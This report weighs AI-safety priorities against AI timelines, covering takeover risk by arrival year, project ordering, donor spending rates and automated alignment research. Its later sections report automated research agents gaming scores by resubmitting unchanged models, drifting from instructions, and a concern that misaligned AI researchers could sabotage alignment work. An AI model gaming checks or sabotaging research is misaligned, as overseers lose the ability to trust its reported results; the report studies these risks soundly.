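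On Taylor's totals, the 2035 future is worth 1.29 times as much as the 2027 one (0.27/0.21), so a project for 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more than a project for 2035 to do as much good. On MacAskill's, it has to reduce the risk by 54% more. For example, to match a cut of one percentage point in a 2035 world, a project would have to cut the risk in a 2027 world by about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures or 1.5 on MacAskill's. A project for 2045 would have to reduce the risk by 75% more than one for 2035 on Taylor's corrected figures, and by about 60% more on MacAskill's.

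MacAskill and Taylor think that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet the 2027 condition. The success curve shows when the difference in risk would be enough by itself to justify working on 2027. If the risk of takeover is 30% in 2027, it has to be below about 20% in 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 16% on MacAskill's. If it is 90% in 2027, it has to be below about 8% in 2035 even on Taylor's figures. A pessimist therefore needs another reason to work on 2027. Better aim could be that reason. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute guessed 1.5 for it in 2015, which is already more than Taylor's threshold and almost equal to MacAskill's. But by late 2026, anyone aiming at the 2027 world had little more than a year left, and a project that missed the date would gain nothing there.

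MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to favour 2035. To reverse that advice, funders would need opportunities that reduce the 2027 risk by 29% or 54% more per dollar. An existing team that could double its output within weeks might qualify, but a new institute almost certainly would not.

All these comparisons still need weighting by how likely each world is.

### How fragile the estimates are

MacAskill and Taylor call many of their numbers guesses and have little confidence in the ranking. Before the exercise, they expected late worlds to have better futures, because early ones seemed so chaotic. They say a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They most want readers to accept that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

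Their caution is justified, because most of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection, which are also the hardest to estimate. Very few people could defend an estimate of humanity's capacity for moral reflection to within five percentage points. Raising Taylor's 2027 figures for those rows to their 2035 levels, by eight and five points, would bring the 2027 total to 0.264 and nearly eliminate the advantage. The same change to MacAskill's figures would raise the 2027 total to 0.064, against 0.068 for 2035.

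MacAskill and Taylor also disagree about why 2045 is worse than 2035. MacAskill's main reason is that people with good enough values are less likely to hold power, particularly if China leads. Taylor's is a greater danger that AI will spread ideas that corrupt people's values. Their similar ratios therefore support each other less than they seem to.

### Would authoritarian states gain from delay?

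Taylor and MacAskill both expect China to have more influence if AI comes late. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over all other countries at 10% in a 2027 world, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States wins the race at 95%, 80% and 50% for the same years. One reader objected that much of the argument depends on this premise, and that Taylor and MacAskill barely explain why the United States should lose its lead.

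AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts an American victory, but that prediction depends on advanced AI arriving early. The forecasters agree that China would be in a strong position if AI's rapid self-improvement began only in the 2030s. They think China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly, or by the late 2030s if it enforces them well. China also has far more energy available than America. On these forecasts, sanctions could make a large difference if advanced AI arrives in 2035, but much less if it arrives in 2045.

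The current gap between American and Chinese AI is weak evidence of who would lead at either an early or a late date. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the best Chinese models are several months or more behind the American ones, and Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that China's position in 2028 depends largely on whether America restricts access to chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from those policies, but the general point is sound. China would gain the lead only if the US failed to keep it or China caught up, not merely because time had passed.

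A second objection concerns how bad a future led by China would be. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* tentatively expects the average person's welfare to be fairly high, but expects such a future to miss most of the possible value. It argues that the best futures may need a lot of moral progress, and that most recent moral progress began in the West. A reader replied that this argument neglects China's philosophical traditions and offers no evidence that Western moral philosophy is stronger.

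An American victory might not be safe for long either. A contributor to *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to ...* points out that the American constitution doesn't prevent democratic decline, and that even a system with a 99% chance of surviving each period has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 periods. The calculation assumes the danger never falls. The argument matters if the winner's institutions will shape the world for centuries.

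Disputing the risk of a dictatorship would not be enough to change the ranking. Even with no chance of extreme concentration of power in 2045, Taylor's total for that year would rise only to 0.209 and MacAskill's to 0.052, both still below the 2035 totals. If we also doubt that Chinese leadership makes good values less likely, we can give 2045 the same figures as 2035 for both power and values. MacAskill's 2045 total then rises to 0.065, which almost closes the gap with 2035, but Taylor's rises only to 0.198. To make 2045 the better date on Taylor's figures, a critic would also have to dispute the 40% chance of avoiding a failure of reflection.

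### Improving the future, and influence over AI developers

Some work, such as preventing AI-assisted coups and helping societies reason better, improves the future without affecting the risk of AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend aiming this work at worlds where advanced AI comes late, such as in 2045. The work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely in late worlds. They don't know whether people will be able to improve the future more in late worlds or in early ones.

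The strength of this argument depends on the level of risk. If takeover risk is 30% in early worlds and 5% in late ones, the work has a 0.70 chance of mattering in early worlds and a 0.95 chance in late ones. Late worlds then have only a 1.36-fold advantage, which would disappear if people could achieve 26% less in them. If the risks are 99% and 80%, late worlds have a 20-fold advantage, which would disappear only if people could achieve 95% less in them. An optimist about takeover risk can therefore easily defend Greenblatt's doubt about this part of the counterargument, but a pessimist would find it very hard to defend.

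Whether such work deserves a large share of effort depends more on Taylor's and MacAskill's totals than on the ratios between years. Suppose the risk of takeover in 2035 is 20%. Removing it completely would gain 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054 on Taylor's figures but only 0.014 on MacAskill's. Making every future without a takeover as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.58 on Taylor's figures and 0.75 on MacAskill's. Nobody knows how to achieve more than a tiny part of this second gain, so its size doesn't show that the work is more effective. It does explain why someone who thinks a future without a takeover would still fall far short of the best might want many more people working on improving such futures. Someone who thinks such a future would probably be excellent has little reason to agree.

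Late-world work would most likely achieve less because people concerned about AI safety had lost influence over whoever builds advanced AI. MacAskill and Taylor note that many of these people now work for or with the leading companies. If those companies build transformative AI soon, they are more likely to use new safety methods and to listen to unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems can suffer. The longer it takes, the more likely a government is to run the decisive project, and officials would probably be harder to reach than company leaders are today. If the project is Chinese, people in the West will have even less influence. If influence fell by half, that would outweigh the optimist's 1.36 and make early-world work about 1.5 times as effective as late-world work, before weighting by probability.

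The loss also affects work against takeover, because a safety technique does nothing if the developer won't use it. But researchers shouldn't apply the discount again if they already accounted for adoption when estimating how much they could reduce the risk.

A community's average influence can also be a poor guide to one person's. An engineer at a leading company may be able to get a safety measure adopted next month, but have no influence at all if a government project replaces the company. A student learning Chinese and studying public policy can do almost nothing before 2028, but might be advising the people in charge by 2045. The student has more influence in late worlds, even if the safety community as a whole has lost most of its current influence by then.

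## What to do now and what to leave until later

The value of starting a project now is the extra good it does compared with starting it later. Suppose a late-world project is worth 80 units if a team starts it today and 72 if the team starts it in five years. Starting it today gains only 8 units. Starting an early-world project worth 20 units gains all 20, because nobody can do it once AI has arrived. The team should therefore start with the early-world project, even though it is worth less overall.

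The main argument for postponing late-world work is that if AI comes late, there will be time to do the work then, and if AI comes early, the work would have been useless anyway. Early-world work can only be done now. The argument applies even to someone who thinks early worlds are unlikely, but it assumes that late-world work keeps most of its value when postponed. Researchers at Forethought point out that some of this work does not. A student who hears about AI safety this year may need a decade to become influential, and a politician usually has to win junior offices before senior ones.

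### Which project should go first

Suppose a team has time for one project now and another in a second period. Transformative AI arrives at the end of the first period with probability p, and otherwise at the end of the second. Project E does a units of good in early worlds. Project L does b units of good in late worlds, but loses a share d of its value if the team starts it second. The expected values are

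E first: p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × b

L first: (1 − p) × b

If L goes first, E is too late to do any good. E should therefore go first when

p × a > (1 − p) × d × b

The left side is what the team loses by postponing E, and the right side is what it loses by postponing L.

If a and b are equal and p is 0.2, Ord's chance of arrival within five years, E should go first only if L would lose less than a quarter of its value by waiting. If p is instead 0.5, as in Greenblatt's forecast, E should go first unless L would lose all its value by waiting, in which case the order makes no difference. The table shows how much of its value L can lose by waiting before it should go first.

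| Good done by E in early worlds, relative to L in late ones | Early worlds 20% likely | Early worlds 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times | E always first | E always first |
| 2 times | 50% | E always first |
| Equal | 25% | E always first |
| Half | 12.5% | 50% |
| One-sixteenth | 1.6% | 6.3% |

The top row uses the earlier success-curve ratio for the optimist about risk, and the bottom row uses the pessimist's. The optimist can postpone late-world work without worrying much about d, but the pessimist should postpone it only if waiting does almost no harm.

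The threshold can change if one project is useful in both early and late worlds. If L does a fifth as much good as E in early worlds, the threshold falls from 25% to 20%. If E also does some good in late worlds, the threshold stays the same, as long as E would do just as much good there if the team started it second.

How much value a project loses by waiting depends on how long it has to wait. Suppose L is Ord's five-year book and E is a project that also takes five years. If the team does E first, the book is ready in year 10 instead of year 5, and on Ord's figures its chance of being in time falls from 80% to about 57%. The book therefore loses about 29% of its expected value. If each project is worth 100 when it is useful, the team can expect 80 from starting with the book and 20 + 57 = 77 from starting with E, so the book should go first by a small margin.

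Now suppose E is the set of rules for monitoring today's models, which take six months to put into force and become obsolete after five years. Doing the rules first delays the book by only six months and gives a total expected value of 95, with 18 from the rules and 77 from the book. Doing the book first gives 80, because the rules would be obsolete before anyone wrote them. A short early-world project can therefore be worth doing first even when a long one is not.

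The team also has to come back to L. Suppose waiting would reduce L's value by only 10%, but there is a 20% chance that the team breaks up or loses interest before it returns. On average, L then has 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of its original value. That 28% loss is enough to put L first on Ord's odds when a and b are equal. People who plan to do late-world work later can roughly estimate their own chance of returning to it from how often they have returned to other things they put off.

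### What determines the cost of waiting

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes five ways the timing of work affects its value. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth are reasons to start early.

To illustrate nearsightedness, Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy would have helped more. She couldn't have known this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until the problem was clearer. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. In the two-period example, a tenfold gain from waiting makes d equal to −9,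 so the team should postpone L even if it has no early-world project to do first.

Cook and Corlouer made a similar guess in 2022. They thought 1% to 30% of research on that era's language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. At a steady rate, the research would lose 4% to 15% of its value a year, so the same research done five years later would keep 1.2 to 2.3 times as much of its value. Waiting may also let cheap AI labour do the work faster, as *You should delay engineering heavy research* argues.

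These guesses are about research done decades before anyone needs it. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher expected it by 2050. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away, but his own median for transformative AI is now only about 12 years away. He also suggested spending about a decade mainly on preparation before turning to research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his schedule it is no longer too early for direct research.

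Course setting means checking whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if they aren't. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be developing more general skills. The sooner it changes course, the less training it wastes. Suppose better priorities would make the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 5% more effective. Each year of delay would then waste the equivalent of a year's work by 55 people, which is a good reason to have a few people study priorities now.

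Self-improvement includes education, better time management and anything else that permanently raises what a person or an organisation can do. Ord points out that people get more use out of a degree if they earn it early in their career. Suppose someone needs three years of training for late-world work and AI arrives in 15 years. If they start training now, they have 12 years to use it. If they spend five years on something else first, they have 7 years, or 42% less time. If AI arrives in 30 years, the same delay reduces the time they have to use their training by only 19%.

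Growth is work that increases the resources available later, such as investing money or recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord thought an extra hour of movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% growth a year, that takes about 25 years, roughly the time he expected to have. In the 12 years to his current median, the same growth would turn one hour into nine. At the 10% to 25% a year that effective altruism has grown, a five-year delay reduces the eventual result by 38% to 67%. On Ord's odds, this work should therefore still go before an equally valuable early-world project.

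Delaying a movement's growth matters much less if the movement will stop growing before AI arrives, because it can start later and still reach the same size in time. Growing too fast can also be harmful. Ord worried that it might change a movement's core values or make the movement more likely to collapse. But money, advocates and political influence have a great advantage over specific research, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter.

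Serial depth is the number of steps that people must do one after another. A builder can't put up the second floor of a skyscraper until the first is finished, and extra workers don't change that. Deep research may also need a long sequence of steps, but Ord was least sure about this effect. He thought it would be foolish to save all the research for the last possible year, but didn't know how many years ahead it had to begin. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. If research is similar, most late-world projects can safely wait. New fields such as AI governance seem to take longer, though much of that time goes into growth rather than a fixed sequence of steps.

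Ord allowed that some specific research could be worth doing early. It can show whether a risk is real, make a subject respectable enough to attract academics, and give a movement something concrete to raise money for. Research done early for these reasons matters for its effect on course setting or growth, so it should be judged by whether it changes anyone's priorities or brings in new people.

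### Changing plans when the evidence changes

People will learn more about when advanced AI will arrive as they work. Delaney argues that switching from a plan for early AI to a plan for late AI is easier than the reverse, because someone who learns that AI will come late has time to make a new plan. A student three years into a doctorate who learns that AI is a year away has far fewer options.

This flexibility can change which project should go first. On Ord's figures, the team with two five-year projects could expect 77 from starting with E and 80 from starting with the book. Suppose it will learn after two years whether AI is going to arrive within the first five. If it starts with E and learns that AI will be late, it can switch to the book and finish in year 7, when the survival probability is 0.70. This raises the expected total to 20 + 70 = 90. If it starts with the book and learns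 that AI will be early, it can switch to E. Suppose E then does only a quarter as much good. Switching adds 5, for an expected total of 85, so E should now go first.

Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes many years and can't be rushed. Some international agreements may be similar. If a treaty needs ten years of negotiation and AI arrives in eleven, a team that spends two years on something else first will have no treaty when AI arrives.

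The argument for postponing research that is useful only if AI comes late will keep coming up, because there will always be other work that would help only if AI arrived in the next few years. A two-year study can wait until AI is a few years away, but a ten-year project has to start earlier, and a community that always puts urgent work first will never start one.

Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on early worlds are slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. That date is around 2033 on Ord's figures and early 2029 on Greenblatt's. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic. It would also be a poor way to choose a single project, for the same reason that the median is a poor deadline.

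### How fast to spend money

Donors can postpone spending more easily than researchers can postpone work, because unspent money can earn a return, while researchers can't save unused time for later.

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens tests whether shorter timelines mean donors should spend faster. In his model, all AI safety donors act as one group with a fixed fund and decide once a decade how much to spend on research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If they have paid for enough research by then, their payoff is the logarithm of the money they have left. If they haven't, everyone dies and the payoff is zero. Saving lets them buy more research later, but raises the chance that AGI arrives before they have bought enough.

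The best spending rate is higher when timelines are shorter. If the median arrival date is 2050, the donors' spending should peak at about 3% of the fund a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Dickens calls this a toy model, and it assumes that money turns into research instantly. The low spending rates also depend on the value of the money left over after AGI. An earlier version counted only the risk of extinction, and its best rates were much higher. Under some conditions, the donors' best choice was to spend the whole fund at once.

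One commenter asked what the model would imply for labour, which seemed scarcer than money. Dickens suggested treating recruitment as the investment. Under that approach, if the field had 1% of the labour it needed, recruitment returned 20% and the median date for AGI was 2050, everyone should recruit until 2050 before starting research. That can't be good advice, because there is an even chance that AGI would arrive before anyone had done research. Dickens was unsure whether he was modelling the question correctly.

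In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model in which a single funder divides its money between safety research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The funder aims to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, discounted for the risk of other catastrophes. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The community was spending at most 3% at the time. The table gives the approximate best rates for 2022 to 2030.

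| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 25% chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium: 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard: 4% | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer also give 6.5% for the hard case with a 2050 median. A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far. The S-shaped success curve probably explains this, since a funder with decades to prepare can save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part.

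These rates are much higher than Dickens's partly because the model gives no value to money the funder has left over after AGI. The model also assumes that spending can't change when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer consider its poor handling of research by outsiders its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, because the funder's own spending matters little if outsiders do a lot. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the roughly 40 inputs, but "sometimes no more". When he replaced single guesses with ranges, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The conclusion that 3% was too slow is therefore much better supported than the 35% figure.

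Cook and Corlouer also tested whether someone who expects AGI soon should save for a late arrival because the early worlds seem hopeless. Saving was the best plan only occasionally, so pessimism about early worlds is not enough to justify it. In one case where saving was best, success was very unlikely at first but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, other catastrophes were unlikely, and influence either stayed affordable or mattered little.

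The 3% figure is now out of date. Cook and Corlouer put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk at $80 million in 2021. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and has substantially increased its giving since. The share of available money that donors spend may not have risen as much, because many of their fortunes have grown along with AI companies.

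The debate in 2026 is whether donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that donors don't need to spend their money before AGI arrives. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) estimates 30% to 50%. Without investment returns, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year. Carol N's is 10% to 18% a year, which is close to Cook and Corlouer's rates for a 2040 median.

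The full reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, points out that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion now, half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, $100 billion a year of other people's giving may have become $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. Even if the others give only a tenth as much, the donor's share falls to 9%. The same reasoning made work more valuable in neglected worlds, and it is a strong argument if other donors do give that much to similar causes.

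Carol N also argues that organisations need time to grow and donors need practice. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that groups may need years to earn policymakers' trust, and that existing donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late. MacAskill accepts that some money should be spent now, particularly on things that will help donors give more effectively later. One commenter attributes the remaining disagreement to MacAskill's view that improving the future matters more than preventing extinction, which makes early risk a weaker reason to spend now.

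Cook and Corlouer added a warning period to their model, in which funders know that AGI is close and can spend some of their savings. This made success more likely, but it also raised the best rate of spending before the warning. The result is weak evidence, because the comparison between spending before and after the warning changes with the unit in which the model counts money. Their main results don't include the warning period.

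Savings invested in AI companies are also a bad way to prepare for late worlds. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely these companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude estimated 10%, and would have guessed higher if anything. Such a crash would probably mean AI was coming later than expected, so donors would lose most of this money in the worlds where late-world projects needed it. Another person suggested that funding would be worth much less in those worlds. That may be true of emergency work, but a small late-world project could need money more if its other donors had also lost theirs. A donor who wants to support late-world work should either pay for some of it now or hold some savings outside AI.

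### What a better forecast is worth

A better forecast is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a team is deciding which of two five-year projects to do first. On Ord's figures, L loses 29% of its value if it waits, and doing L first is slightly better. E should go first once the chance of an early world rises above about 22%. If the team learns that the chance is 25%, switching to E first raises its expected value only from 75 to 78, compared with a rise from 50 to about 86 if it learns that the chance is 50%.

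Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found a similar pattern when he compared short timelines (median 2027) with medium ones (median 2039). If a funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines becomes nearly certain of short ones, changing its spending to match raises its expected chance of success by about 40%. The opposite change raises it by about 20%. These gains are proportional, so a 10% chance would rise to 14% in the first case and 12% in the second. Cook bases them on his own guesses about the inputs and trusts them less than the earlier spending results.

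The figures are for a problem of medium difficulty. The largest gains went to funders who were wrongly confident in short timelines when the problem was hard, because they had spent money early that would have done more good later. Changing the probability of short timelines by less than ten percentage points, or moving it between 40% and 60%, made little or no difference.

Most forecasting news is not worth much of a funder's time. Someone who is 95% sure that advanced AI will arrive by 2030, and is giving up training or savings because of it, has far more to gain from checking that forecast. Cook thought the community was spending too slowly even for medium timelines, so in 2022 a donor could support faster spending without deciding which forecast was right.

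## Unfinished research that automated researchers could take up

So far, this report has assigned no value to research that is still unfinished when transformative AI arrives. Under the formula S × v, where S is the chance that the payoff comes before AI does, a team that is four years into a five-year project when AI arrives gets no credit for its work. This may undervalue the work if AI systems can finish the project.

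Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that research that might take people decades to turn into anything practical can still matter if advanced AI comes early. Nesov is thinking mainly of agent foundations and decision theory. When AI systems start doing alignment research, people will be able to hand over only lines of research that someone has already described clearly. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can go into the instructions, and without one, people have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. People can also direct the AI better if they understand the subject better, so it can be important to make as much partial progress as possible in the years or months before AI takes off.

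Adding this possibility to the formula gives

expected value = S × v + (1 − S) × q × s × v

Here q is the chance that automated researchers take up the work in time, and s is the share of the work's full value that the partial progress then adds. If the AI would have reached the same result without that progress, s is zero. The table uses 0.3 for both.

| S | Value if unfinished work is useless | Value if AI may take it up | How good the project must be, relative to an immediate one |
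|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Ord, five-year project) | 0.80v | 0.82v | 1.22 times, down from 1.25 |
| 0.5 (Greenblatt, five-year project) | 0.50v | 0.545v | 1.8 times, down from 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.10v | 0.18v | 5.5 times, down from 10 |

The correction hardly matters on Ord's figures, but it nearly doubles the value for someone who is 90% sure that AI will come first. Even someone certain of that would value the project at 0.09v, so the argument does not depend on long timelines. The title of Nesov's post is still too strong, because short timelines would leave the value of slow research unchanged only if q and s were both 1.

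The value of s depends on how much of the project is finished when AI arrives. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, and a five-year project begun at the end of 2026 would be a quarter finished by then. Suppose s is 0.1 if AI arrives in the first half of the project and 0.5 if it arrives in the second. Greenblatt's forecast makes the two equally likely, so the average s is 0.3. If the team left the work that others could build on until the last year, s would be much lower.

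### Who directs the automated researchers

A q of 0.3 could be the product of a 60% chance that capable AI researchers exist for long enough before the decisive events and a 50% chance that someone then assigns them this project. Several of the replies to Nesov are about the chance that someone assigns it.

Nikola Jurkovic thinks the leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI workforce does, or will leave the choice to the AI. If they don't respect a line of research, the AI agents will probably never pursue it and the human work on it will be wasted. Jurkovic therefore wants researchers to focus on building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Credentials and good relations with the companies would also help researchers get hired as supervisors, if there is a period when AI can carry out research but not manage it.

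John Wentworth replied that company leaders will probably not matter much. No company is far ahead of the rest, and as long as one of them sells access to a nearly leading model, outsiders can use it for whatever they like. Those outsiders would do better to learn how to use AI researchers productively than to lobby executives.

This disagreement has a large effect on the estimate. We can keep the 60% chance that capable AI researchers exist in time, and set s to 0.3 and S to 0.1. If the project depends on company leaders choosing it, and the chance of that is one in ten, q is 0.06 and the project is worth about 0.12v. If its authors can run the agents themselves, q is 0.6 and the project is worth 0.26v.

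Lucas Teixeira objected that AI companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models to the public, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind the leader could be far less capable.

So far Wentworth has been right about the cost. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to answer real research questions and gave each $3,000 to spend on model use over six days. Both left more than half unspent. But Ruthenis's worry about access has some support. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research.

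AI companies give safety research as a whole a small share of their computing power. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety, and 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. The 6% is not an estimate of q, since a theoretical project needs little computing, but an unfashionable agenda would still have to compete with a lot of other work for attention.

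Public access also solves only part of Jurkovic's problem, since a developer still has to adopt whatever an outsider finishes.

### What else the researcher could have done

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie agrees that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing. But he thinks short timelines make slow research about ten times less useful. If that means unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value, q × s is 0.1, close to the 0.09 used for the table. So Segerie and Nesov could agree on the numbers and still disagree about what people should do.

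Segerie's main objection is that if AI is a few years away or less, time spent on theory is time not spent on policy or on making current systems safer. If q × s and S are both 0.1, a slow project has to be 5.3 times as good as one that is useful immediately. A gifted theorist who would make a poor engineer might meet that threshold, but someone who could do either job well probably would not.

Segerie also doubts that current work on agent foundations is heading in the right direction, and fears that it could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it. This means s can include a loss. Suppose an agenda has a 70% chance of being sound and adding 0.5v, and a 30% chance of misleading the AI researchers and subtracting 0.5v. Then s is only 0.2. Segerie asks whether theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before. That would not make the argument wrong, but it is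 a good reason to have someone outside the field estimate q and s.

### Whether anyone could trust the result

A commenter, Haiku, rejected the whole idea, arguing that the AI doing the research would be misaligned. If the AI sabotaged a project, taking it up could be worse than leaving it unfinished.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated alignment research would have a serious problem even without sabotage. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. An AI trained on human approval is left with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Later experiments would expose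 such errors in many sciences, but in alignment research people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

This is a strong objection to handing over agent foundations, where much of the work is hard to check. It also suggests which kind of partial progress is most useful. The commenter Mis-Understandings concluded that if AI help is close, people should focus on working out how to verify an approach and whether it is workable. A theorist who can't prove a result can still state exactly what a proof would have to show, which makes an AI's attempt much easier to check.

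### Tasks that will soon be cheap

The prospect of AI researchers can also reduce the value of work that people would finish in time. The term S × v is correct only if nobody else will do the job. If AI will soon do it for almost nothing, doing it by hand only gets the result sooner.

Suppose a team would need three years to build a set of safety tests, which would then do 10 units of good a year until they became obsolete in year ten. If AI can't build the same tests before year ten, the work is worth 70. If AI can build them in a week from year four onwards, the team gains only one year of use, worth 10, and gives up three years it could have spent on something else. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected value of the work is 40. The team therefore needs an estimate of when AI will be able to build these particular tests, as well as a forecast for transformative AI.

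Some software work already takes this little human effort. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Someone who had started the same work by hand at the beginning of 2025 would have been about a third of the way through by then.

Jurkovic recommends delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort compared with other work. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to build credibility, since a working system may impress a company more than a theory does.

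Research that consists largely of waiting, however, can be worth starting now even if AI will do all the analysis. One commenter pointed out that most research on ageing involves collecting data on very slow processes. A better AI could analyse the data faster, but it couldn't collect what nobody recorded in earlier years.

### Evidence from 2026 on automated research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closest to measuring s. The study used automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to two days. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and trained the model for about half an hour per attempt, trying to raise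 its scores on public benchmarks.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then started one run from each idea and compared these runs with 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so s was close to zero for this kind of work.

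The result applies to a narrow kind of partial progress. Each idea represented at most a day's work, and the agents could abandon it after a fair trial. All the runs also drew on the same published research, so the experiment measured what one more idea added to that research. When the team removed the survey of earlier research from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. That is weak evidence that earlier human work helped, because the team did only one run of each kind.

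The agents' choices of method support Nesov's view more clearly. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from a 2023 paper, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. Chen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the dominant literature. Published human research therefore steers AI researchers, but they may overlook an obscure theory unless someone tells them to work on it, as Jurkovic worries.

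The experiment is better evidence that improving benchmark scores will soon be cheap. People had proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and the winning method was the best of roughly 150. Even so, someone who plans to spend a year raising these scores by hand would probably save the world very little time.

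Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. Most often, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. The team could check the agents' code and score every model automatically, which would be much harder to do for a new decision theory.

Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to conceptual work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent built on the same Claude model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

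The reasons for the failure suggest what a human's notes might add. The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' early ones, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in many of the same ways.

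A researcher who had worked on the question for months could have told the agents which ideas deserved a better test, so s might be large for this kind of problem. But the agents also drifted from explicit instructions as the days went by, so they might have ignored good notes too. The experiment can't show whether notes would have helped, because the authors gave the agents no hints about promising approaches. Giving a second agent the authors' half-finished notes and comparing its paper with the first agent's would test Nesov's argument much more directly. Any such test would also need more than two questions and, ideally, graders who did not know that AI had written the papers.

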